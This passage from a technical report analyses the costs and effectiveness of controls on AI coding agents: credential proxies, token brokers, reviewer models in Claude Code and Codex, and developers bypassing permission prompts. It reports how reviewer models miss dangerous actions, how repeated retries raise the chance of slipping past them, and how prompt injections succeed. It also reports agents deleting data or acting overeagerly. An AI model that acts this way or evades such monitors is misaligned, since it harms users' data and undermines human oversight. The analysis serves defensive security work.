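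Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy on the developer's own machine. The sandbox contains a placeholder, and the proxy overwrites the login header with the real key as the request leaves. LangChain's *How auth proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* explains that the agent needs the ability to call a service, "not possession of the credential itself". The healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* put a proxy beside each agent's container after an audit found keys in shell settings, project folders and configuration files that any user could read.

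A proxy can also protect keys that the team cannot make temporary. Some older services accept only a fixed key, and South suggests a gateway that takes a modern token from the agent and swaps it for the fixed key. The key remains a standing credential, but the agent can't copy it into a log or a commit.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether sandboxed code could obtain a key that such a system was protecting. The code searched its environment settings and 12 common file locations, and sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive. The key never appeared, although an authenticated request to GitHub worked. All 16 probes gave the expected security result, but the researchers were testing their own company's product and did not try redirected requests or a compromised destination.

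Their test also revealed an ordinary configuration error. For one service, the system put the key in a request header instead of the web address, where the service expected it. Nothing leaked, but the connection didn't work. A team should allow time to test each service, because a wrong setting can stop an agent's work.

The proxy does little about excessive permissions. Kenney and colleagues rated their own system on a risk scale with a maximum of 25. They judged that it cut the risk of pasting secrets into prompts from 25 to 4, but the risk of connections with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The second risk fell less because a token with write access keeps that access when a proxy attaches it.

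Limiting a key to one website doesn't stop an agent from leaking data through that site, and neither does a sandbox's network filter that allows the whole domain. In an example from *Aegis OS* (2026), an agent that may use a GitHub key only on GitHub's address could still publish private code there as a public snippet. The *Aegis OS* proxy therefore checks the request's path and content before it supplies the key.

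The proxy must also be the only route to the protected service. Kodathala tested two agent programs with an outside gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never contacted the gateway.

Closing those other routes can interrupt ordinary work. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), cloud logins and publishing tokens sit in fixed places that a team can always hide, but other secrets sit in a project's own settings files. Hiding those files can break the project, while leaving them readable exposes the secrets to an agent under an attacker's influence. A team can often avoid this choice by filling the files with credentials for a test system that holds no customer data.

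Keeping every key in one place gives attackers a more valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets its customers stored there. The company advised affected users to replace their keys. Short lifetimes and narrow scopes still matter when a proxy holds the keys, because they limit what an attacker gains by breaking into it.

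### Building the broker and moving services to it

Staff time costs far more than the tokens. The broker that He and Yu built has about 4,200 lines of code, not counting tests, and they ran three copies of it with a shared database. A coding agent could write much of that code quickly, but the team would still have to review it carefully because the broker controls the team's most powerful credentials. The team would then have to change its cloud permissions so that production systems accept requests only from the broker.

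There are few published measurements of migration effort, so every quantity in this table except the 137 ms is an assumption. The table is for a team with 20 services, five of which accept only fixed keys, and staff time that costs $100 an hour.

| Cost | Assumption | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 50,000 changes at 137 ms each | $38 |
| Building and reviewing the broker | 5 weeks | $20,000 |
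| Moving 15 services to temporary tokens | 1 day each | $12,000 |
| Setting up the proxy for 5 old services | 2 days each | $8,000 |
| Maintenance | 2 days a month | $19,200 |
| **Total** | | **about $59,000** |

Shorter credential lifetimes would save $4,400, far less than this would cost, but the $90,000 saved by narrower scope would cover it. A cheaper plan would capture much of the larger saving. If only three services can destroy live data, the team could spend a week setting up its cloud provider's token service and a day moving each of the three to it, for about $6,400. The other services can wait until someone has to change them anyway.

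Whether SPIRE is worth running depends on how many programs a team has and where they run. Prakash, who proposes an alternative, objects that SPIRE needs dedicated servers and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. *Federating Trust Perimeters* emphasises that, after the initial set-up, one engineer can manage thousands of certificates through a few configuration files. Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production. A small team whose agents all run in one cloud can probably rely on the provider's built-in identities.

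Neither choice solves the problem of agents that work across companies. South notes that SPIFFE depends on control of the machines it checks, and one company can't normally inspect another's. The companies therefore need a separate agreement about which tokens to trust.

### When a token expires or the broker fails

A task that outlasts its token needs a new one. With 15-minute tokens, an eight-hour overnight run uses 32. At He and Yu's median speed, minting all 32 takes about 1.5 seconds, so renewal adds almost no delay when it succeeds.

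If one request in 1,000 fails and the agent stops, about 3% of overnight runs will end early. At $20 an hour, a night of 13 idle hours costs $260, so the average cost is about $8 per run. Retrying once after each failure would reduce that average to about a cent, provided the failures are unrelated.

They are closely related in an outage. The times in this table come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* and Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

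| Date | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 October 2025 | AWS's token service returned errors in one US region | Two periods of 88 minutes |
| 8 December 2025 | An automatic key change broke permission checks in Azure's China and US government clouds | About 9 hours and 3 hours |
| 22 December 2025 | Some Azure customers could not activate temporary roles | About 10 hours |
| 3 February 2026 | Programs in two US regions had trouble getting Azure identity tokens | About 6 hours |

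*Azure outage disrupts VMs and identity services for over 10 hours* (Singal, 2026) gives a longer time for the February outage because it includes earlier trouble with virtual machines. The December key change is a warning about standing credentials as well. The key belonged to a service that still needed people to coordinate each replacement, but someone had left automatic replacement switched on.

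Retrying can make an outage worse. In February, repeated retries overloaded Azure's identity service in one region and then in a second. Adding servers didn't fix the problem, and Microsoft had to remove all traffic before it could repair the service. An agent should therefore wait longer after each failed attempt.

Expired credentials can also prolong an outage. During the AWS incident, some machines in its Redshift data service could not renew their credentials, so AWS's automation tried to replace them but couldn't start new ones. AWS restored the last affected Redshift systems about 28 hours after the trouble began, although the original database fault lasted less than three hours.

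Renewing tokens early gives an agent some protection if the token service fails. An agent that replaces a 900-second token halfway through its life can always keep working for at least 450 seconds without the service. However, a token stolen while in use also stays valid longer, for an average of 675 seconds instead of 450. To get through an 88-minute failure this way, the agent would need tokens that last about three hours, and a stolen one would work for more than two hours on average.

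For most teams, occasional idle time costs less than the added exposure from longer-lived credentials. If an outage idled 20 agents for three hours, at $20 an hour each, the team would lose $1,200. The cost of relying on short-lived tokens would be lower, because some token requests succeed during an outage and the same incident may also stop the databases and servers the agents need.

A team that runs its own broker can cause outages. He and Yu's broker rejects every request if it loses contact with the service that lists cancelled approvals for more than five seconds. This prevents an attacker from using a cancelled approval but also stops harmless work. They keep a separate emergency route for people, with its own credentials and records. Those credentials must stay out of the agents' reach, because a standing backup key in a configuration file would bring back the risk the broker was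 built to remove.

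## Having a second model review actions

A credential broker can confirm that a change matches its approval, but a person or a model still has to decide whether to approve it. Asking a person costs $8.47 per interruption in the earlier example, and Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A reviewer model can make the same decision in a few seconds, usually for a few cents or less. Anthropic and OpenAI both include one with their coding agents. The products differ in which actions they review and what they show the reviewer.

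### Choosing which actions to review

Claude Code's auto mode allows reads and edits inside the project folder without review, along with actions that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter. The second model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip review.

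The review has two stages. In the first, the reviewing model is told to give a one-word answer and to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent proceeds. If it flags the action, it receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer is final.

Anthropic gives its reviewer the user's messages and the agent's actions, but leaves out the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps instructions hidden in a file or web page from reaching the reviewer. But the reviewer may lack a fact it needs. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent picks a job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic tried including the omitted material, but the reviewer got worse at handling overeager actions. With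 only the agent's actions, the reviewer had the fewest misses, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox and asks for approval to run a command or edit a file outside it, or to contact a blocked website. When Auto-review is on, these requests go to a second Codex agent instead of a person, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This reviewer receives tool output and can look up missing facts through read-only checks, so it has more context than Anthropic's reviewer but is also more exposed to hidden instructions.

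### What the second stage saves and costs

Anthropic published these results for auto mode in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

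The second stage reviews only actions the first has flagged, so it can release actions but never block new ones. For every 10,000 harmless actions, it cuts false stops from about 850 to 40, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The formula shows when that exchange is worthwhile. In the running example, the expected damage is $2.00 per action, so missing another 10.4% of dangerous actions costs about 21 cents per action. If each false stop costs $2, avoiding 8.1 of them per 100 actions saves 16 cents per action, so the first stage alone would do slightly better. If each false stop interrupts a person at a cost of $8.47, the saving rises to 69 cents and the second stage is clearly worth having.

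Adding the second stage saves money when a false stop costs more than about 1.3 times the expected damage per action. In a sandbox that has cut the expected damage to 10 cents, that threshold is 13 cents. For a request to delete the live database, with expected damage of $1,680, it is more than $2,100. A team could therefore reasonably use both stages for routine work and let the cautious first stage alone decide on deletions.

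The 52 overeager actions are too few to show whether the second stage is worth adding. The 17% miss rate represents about 9 of the 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. For the first stage alone, the range is roughly 2% to 17%. If the second stage added 5 percentage points of misses instead of 10, it would be the better choice even if each false stop cost $2. Anthropic has so few cases because each one requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody to notice. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

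Checking actions in two stages also costs less. Suppose a one-word answer costs half a cent and a reasoned answer costs 3 cents. Getting a one-word answer for every action and a reasoned answer for only 8.5% of them would cost about 0.8 cents per action on average, compared with 3 cents for reasoning about every action. The actual saving may be larger, because the second stage can reuse nearly all the processing from the first.

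### Ten thousand actions at OpenAI

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate how Auto-review works inside OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

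With Auto-review, only three of the 720 actions outside the sandbox interrupted someone, whereas all 720 would have done so under manual approval. This 240-fold reduction is in line with OpenAI's overall figure of roughly 200-fold. At $8.47 per interruption, the cost drops from about $6,100 to $25. OpenAI cautions that the proportions depend on the work and on how a team sets up its sandbox.

The sandbox also makes each review more likely to catch a dangerous action. If all the dangerous actions were among the 720, they would be about 14 times as common there as among all 10,000.

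Even three stops can matter overnight. At this rate, an agent that takes five actions a minute would stop about once every 11 hours, so it would have roughly an even chance of finishing an eight-hour run without stopping.

OpenAI measured recall mostly on synthetic cases because its employees' sessions contain too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. Auto-review also scored 96.1% on a monitoring benchmark, which counts a success if the reviewer rejects any action in a sequence. That is easier than stopping the specific action that does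 the damage.

These figures don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, which caught 83% of the real overeager actions in its test. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise, and Anthropic's reviewer did better on its own synthetic test than on real actions, although the synthetic test covered a different kind of harm.

Trębacz and colleagues measured false stops using real requests that employees had already approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them, so its false-stop rate on those requests was at most 0.9%. Some of the denials may have been correct, because people often approve dangerous commands.

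### Letting the agent continue after a denial

Even if the reviewer rarely stops harmless actions, most of its denials are likely to be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 reviewed actions include 100 dangerous ones. At Anthropic's rates, the reviewer would stop 83 of those and about 400 harmless actions. The consequences of a wrong denial therefore matter a great deal.

Both companies give the agent the reason for a denial and tell it to look for a safer method instead of a way around the block. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Shall We Approve?* from a reviewer they built. A user asked an agent to run a database migration, but the project's migration command would also have deleted three tables. The reviewer blocked the command, citing data loss and the lack of a backup. The agent then read the script, copied the database and ran only the migration step.

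If an agent takes a minute to find another method, that minute costs 33 cents at $20 an hour. In OpenAI's snapshot, four of the seven denials would cost 33 cents each and the other three would interrupt a person at $8.47 each, for an average of $3.82 per denial. If the reviewer hadn't returned a reason with each denial, all seven might have interrupted someone. The difference is larger at night, because an early halt can waste $260 of agent time.

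An agent that can keep trying might eventually get a dangerous action past the reviewer. If the reviewer misses 17% of such attempts and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. Real mistakes are probably related, since a reviewer that rejects one deletion is likely to reject a similar one, but repeated attempts still add risk.

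Both products therefore limit repeated denials. As mentioned earlier, Claude Code's limits are three in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews for the same request. A low false-stop rate makes harmless work less likely to reach these limits. An agent would reach 20 false stops after about 235 reviewed actions at a rate of 8.5%, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%.

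In an unattended run, the agent has nobody to ask, and in March Anthropic described ending such runs at the limit. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, states that the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working. This can save a night's work, but it also lets a persistent agent make further attempts. If Anthropic's server returns no decision, Claude Code denies the action, so a fault in the reviewer can delay work much as a failed token service does.

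A user can overrule a denial. In Codex, the user's approval covers one retry of the same action, and the reviewer still checks that retry, with the approval included in its context.

### Fees and delay per check

When Anthropic launched auto mode, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the feature might have a "small impact" on cost and delay, but gave no figures. Independent measurements suggest that the delay usually costs more than running the second model.

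Wu and colleagues, who work at Singapore Management University, recorded both for their own reviewer, with and without a trial run of each command. They also ran Claude Code's auto mode with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the reviewer. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested small models that do nothing but classify actions. This table adds the cost of delay at $20 an hour:

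| Reviewer | Model fee per check | Typical delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, Beno | 0.05 cents | 0.12 s | 0.1 cents |
| General model, Wu and colleagues | 0.1 cents | 3.3 s | 1.9 cents |
| General model with trial run, Wu and colleagues | 0.1 cents | 3.7 s | 2.2 cents |
| Auto mode with substitute model, Wu and colleagues | At most 0.9 cents | Not measured | |

All three totals are below the 5 cents assumed in the original example. The fast classifier costs the least, but its accuracy depended heavily on how Beno worded the rules. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised its recall from 89.3% to 98.2% and cut the share of 252 harmless actions it wrongly stopped from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno used synthetic actions and works for a company that sells approval software, so a team should repeat the test on its own logs.

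Reviews can still account for a large share of model costs. In Wu and colleagues' test, auto mode's reviewer cost up to 5.5 cents per task, while the agent cost 0.35 cents. The gap is partly due to the agent's very cheap model, and the reviewer's figure leaves out the discount for text the model has already processed. However, each check resends part of the conversation, so reviews cost more in long sessions.

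One Codex user complained about Auto-review's high usage in the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*. The team's dashboard showed 12,092 turns in a month, far more of them from Auto-review than from the models the team had chosen. The cost can't be worked out from the number of turns, and the user also asked whether the turns counted towards paid usage. Another member replied that every request needing permission triggers a review.

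OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox to reduce the number of review requests. A team might give the agent write access to one scratch folder it often uses, or allow the exact command that runs its tests. Allowing every Python command would also reduce reviews, but it would remove much of the protection. dsebastien notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that Claude Code no longer charges separately for reviews on most accounts.

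Model reviews cost much less than interrupting a person. Even at 0.9 cents per check, one $8.47 interruption costs as much as about 950 reviews. Assuming OpenAI's recall and false-stop rates, 2 cents per check and an average of $3.82 per false stop, a model reviewer would be worth about $1.75 per action in the running example, compared with a loss of $8.20 for the approval prompt.

### How much faster the work goes

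According to the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Claude Code runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. In the earlier example, the agent worked 40% of the time and spent the rest waiting for approval. With a ninth as many prompts, it would work 86% of the time and finish more than twice as much in a day.

That is far more than the 25% gain in pull requests among adopters. But people still have to choose tasks and review results, and many developers do other work while an agent waits.

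Neither figure isolates the effect of auto mode. Adopters may have better automated tests or tasks that suit long runs. The ninefold figure covers all Claude Code usage, which reduces this problem, but new models may also have lengthened the runs. A team could get a clearer answer by turning on auto mode for a random half of its developers for a month, then counting both the changes each half shipped and those that later had to be reversed.

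In one of Vorwerck's customer stories, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Zhou had previously built his own reviewer, which approved about 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person through Slack. This setup works well during the day but could stall a job overnight.

At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included a denial. False stops alone could produce this figure, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the reviewer is useful. At a false-stop rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false stop. Gusto would need to read a sample of the denials to learn how many were justified.

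### Harm in flagged sessions and prompt-injection tests

In the flagged sessions that Anthropic compared, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). A model graded the sessions for severity from 0 to 10, and the gap held at every level tested.

Those percentages can't be applied to all sessions without knowing how often the safety systems flagged sessions in each mode. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the result so that auto mode had the higher rate. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of sessions in each mode.

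OpenAI investigated unexpected file deletions by GPT-5.6. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the deletions most commonly happened when full access was enabled and neither a sandbox nor Auto-review was in use. The agent tried to redefine the home folder as a temporary one, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Auto-review might well have stopped that command, but the statement doesn't include the number of sessions in each mode, so readers can't calculate how much Auto-review lowered the rate of deletions.

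For prompt injection, Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against several models:

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the result Anthropic emphasises, that no attacks succeeded with it on, is little evidence of what its reviewer added. The Codex result is more informative about reviewers, because Auto-review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

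If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put a ceiling of about 0.4% on the true success rate. But the test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the ceiling to about 4%, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test. Willison welcomed auto mode as an improvement on constant approvals but wanted more independent confirmation of the result. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher later got past auto mode with an attack that was not in the test set.

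### Vague instructions and hidden effects

Anthropic found that when its reviewer missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not authorised it to overwrite the code's shared history.

Review by a second model is much less reliable when instructions are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions that followed. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which skip the review. Of the 160 actions that did reach the reviewer, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

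Ji and colleagues stress that these results don't contradict Anthropic's, since they deliberately chose difficult cases. They also tested the version available in early April 2026. But a team whose developers write vague requests should expect recall well below 83%. At the rates Ji and colleagues found for reviewed actions, the reviewer in the running example would still save about 47 cents per action if each false stop cost 33 cents for a retry. If each false stop cost $3.82, the reviewer would lose about 64 cents per action.

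Clearer instructions add almost no overhead. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to allow a blocked action must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch the agent will overwrite. The reviewer also enforces limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push", but it can lose them when Claude Code shortens a long session, whereas a written rule that forbids the action stays in effect.

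Some harmful commands look safe. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking project tool deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a version that had the same request and command but a safe tool. Auto mode, with the substitute reviewer model, blocked the key command in 3.9% of both the dangerous and the safe tasks, so it could not tell them apart.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a copy of the workspace with no network access and shows the reviewer what changed. Caper keeps the result if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. It blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked only 1.0% of the safe tasks. When Wu and colleagues replaced the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper, harmful outcomes fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They designed these tasks as well as Caper, but the same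 replacement also reduced harm on a benchmark by other researchers, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

A trial run adds only about half a second to an allowed command. It can't help with a command that has to change a live cloud service, because restoring the local copy won't undo the change.

Both companies warn against relying on a reviewer alone. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review does not guarantee security. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. Anthropic recommends using auto mode in isolated environments and having people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

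Some customers review certain agent actions themselves. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action. At Nuro, Zhou reviews anything the agent writes to colleagues before it is sent.

The earlier figures support a human check for the most dangerous requests. If a request carries $1,680 of expected damage and the reviewing model misses 17% of dangerous actions, about $286 of expected loss remains. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught about 5% of the commands that the model had missed. At that rate, a person would prevent another $14 of expected loss at a cost of $8.47 for the interruption.

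## How friction leads people to bypass controls

Developers can bypass a control by switching it off, or by leaving it on but writing a rule so broad that the control no longer applies. A reviewer model that stops 89% of dangerous commands, for example, stops none when it is switched off. A control's real value therefore depends on how common both kinds of bypass are.

### A limited tolerance for security work

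For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The decision depended mainly on what employees expected to gain and lose by complying. The paper argues that people accept only a limited amount of security effort, which a company should manage like a financial budget. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the same research, perceived effort matters more than measurable effort, and it accumulates across tasks. A developer who has spent the morning on password resets may therefore have little patience left for an agent's prompts.

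Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people are often right to ignore security advice. In his example, an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses 10 hours, which averages 360 seconds per user per year, or just under one second a day. A precaution that takes more than a second a day therefore wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. Users also had little money at stake, because banks refunded most online fraud.

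Herley's example counts only the user's own time, but an agent can destroy the company's data. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a deletion that costs $168,000, as in the PocketOS estimate. The expected annual loss is $1,680 per developer, which would pay for about four minutes of each working day at $100 an hour. If the developer would personally lose only 10 hours, they should accept only about a second and a half a day, less than it takes to answer one prompt. For the company, spending four minutes a day would be justified only if the precaution prevented every such deletion. Prompts that stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, would justify about 33 seconds a day, or six prompts.

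### Lessons from browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 7% of Firefox's malware warnings but 70% of Chrome's certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a website's identity. Malware warnings were almost always correct, while badly configured sites often triggered certificate warnings.

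Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning with simpler language, a bright button for the safe choice, and the option to continue behind an "Advanced" link. The share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, as Felt, Ainslie and colleagues reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). Surveys found that people still understood the warning poorly, so the design had steered them without informing them. This technique suits warnings where stopping is usually the safe choice, but it would work badly for routine agent prompts, where the right answer is nearly always yes.

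The best causal evidence comes from *A Week to Remember* (2016), in which Weinberger and Felt randomly varied how long Chrome remembered each user's decision to ignore a certificate warning. Longer periods meant fewer repeat warnings.

| Chrome remembered the decision for | Warnings heeded | Users who reversed an earlier decision |
|---|---|---|
| The browser session | 56% | 16% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
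| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Random assignment shows that the storage period caused the differences, but users did not necessarily become more attentive. If they heed 56 of every 100 warnings and the browser stops showing 20 repeats they would have ignored, they now heed 56 of 80, or 70%, without changing their behaviour. The experiment shows that a browser can remove many warnings without making people ignore a larger share of the rest, but not whether people read the remaining warnings more carefully.

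The last column shows the drawback of remembering a decision. More people changed their minds when the warning returned, so some had probably been relying on a mistaken decision until then. Google chose one week as a compromise. In Claude Code, by contrast, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves the approval permanently for that project and command, according to Anthropic's documentation.

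### How often developers bypass agent controls

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command for a code interpreter such as Python or Node. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad, because a Python script can delete files, contact websites and start other programs.

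Judging by Anthropic's wording, the 5% and 43% are probably shares of all active users. In that case, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are instead shares of the people who wrote rules, about 24% of users had a very broad one. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This overstates bypass, because it includes people who only stopped the agent from asking before it ran their tests. The finding that 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off is a clearer measure, but it may understate the share of actions that went unchecked, since agents can do more in a session without interruptions. If those sessions averaged three times as many actions as the others, they would account for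 half of all actions.

OpenAI found that some of its own staff also bypassed controls. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, though they give no percentage. One employee had given Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

Public settings files provide a check from outside the two companies. UpGuard (2026), a security vendor, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. About 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% any Node command, and 22.2% any use of the command that deletes files. "Find", which looks like a harmless search tool but can run other programs, was allowed in 29.0%. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade anything.

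These percentages are lower than Anthropic's, but UpGuard counted files and Anthropic counted people. If 15% of files contain a broad rule, the rules are spread at random, and each developer has four projects, about 48% of developers would have at least one such file. UpGuard's sample is also unusual, since most developers keep these files out of shared projects.

Independent surveys suggest that many developers who leave permission prompts on pay them little attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 20.6% approved requests by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time, while 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved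 at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 36% for actions involving the internet and outside services, and 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files.

Both surveys relied on self-reports from volunteers, so neither gives a reliable rate for all developers. None of the figures from the surveys, the settings files or the vendors measures how many employees bypass every control on their company's approved agent by switching to an unapproved one.

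### Is friction the cause?

Many of these developers were trying to avoid interruptions. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. For example, a prompt to run a project's set-up script doesn't show what the script will do.

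A broken control can leave people with even less choice. In a Cursor forum thread, *Sandboxed shell commands intermittently hang indefinitely*, a developer reported that about one in three sandboxed commands never finished. If hangs occur independently, an agent that runs ten commands has less than a 2% chance of avoiding a hang. The reply described a known fault and first suggested turning the sandbox off as a workaround. It also suggested moving the project to a different file system, which would keep the protection but take more work.

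There are other reasons to turn prompts off:

- Skill. Akhawe and Felt found that users of Linux and of early test versions of browsers often ignored warnings more than others did, perhaps because they were more technical. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have replaced approval of each step with closer supervision of the whole job.
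- Trust. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.0% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted.
- A safe environment. In the same survey, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Turning prompts off there may be a sensible decision.

Ignorance of the risks seems a weaker explanation than friction. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Warning developers about incidents is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

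A better test of friction is to reduce it and see whether people bypass controls less often. OpenAI reduced it by introducing Auto-review. By April 2026, most of the tokens (units of text the model processes) that OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app came from Auto-review sessions, and the share was growing. But Trębacz and colleagues don't report how much usage came from Full Access mode, which has no sandbox or approvals, before and after the change. If the staff who switched to Auto-review had previously approved each action by hand, bypass might not have fallen at all. Long unattended jobs also use more tokens, so a few heavy users could account for much of the shift.

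Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because it believed permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards turning off checks entirely. Anthropic's account does not include the number of bypasses before or after the change.

Friction is probably one reason people bypass controls, given what developers say and how browser users behaved, but its share of the total is unknown. Halving the number of prompts may therefore not halve bypasses, especially if many of a team's developers turn prompts off because they trust the agent.

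### Multiplying recall by use

Whatever its cause, bypass lowers the share of dangerous actions that a control stops. If r is recall and b is the share of users who bypass the control, then

effective protection = r·(1 − b)

If everyone's work carries the same risk, a control that catches 90% of dangerous actions but that 60% of users bypass stops 36% of those actions (0.9 × 0.4). A control that catches 60% but that only 10% of users bypass stops 54% (0.6 × 0.9). With the original example's expected damage of $2.00 per action, the stricter control prevents $0.72 of loss per action and the weaker one prevents $1.08. The stricter control would prevent more loss only if fewer than 40% of users bypassed it.

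By the same calculation, manual approval in Claude Code appears to protect less than its low recall implies. If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompted, and a quarter of sessions run without prompts, about 10% of dangerous commands are caught overall. A reviewer model that catches 89% would provide about the same protection even if people bypassed it in 88% of sessions.

A team should count as bypass only the sessions or actions that a control did not check. People who leave prompts on but approve them without reading lower the prompts' recall, and Anthropic's 13.6% figure already includes them. Counting them as bypass too would count their inattention twice.

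Bypassing a control can even save a company money if the control costs more than the losses it prevents. In the earlier comparison of approval gates, each prompt for a routine command lost $8.20, while each prompt before deleting a storage volume saved $277. Turning off both would leave the company better off if there were more than about 34 routine prompts for every deletion request. Keeping only the deletion prompt would save even more, but a developer who turns off all prompts with a single switch loses that one too.

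### When bypassers do the riskiest work

The simple formula fails if people who bypass a control do more dangerous work than those who keep it. Suppose the expected damage from a bypasser's work is k times as high as from anyone else's. Effective protection becomes

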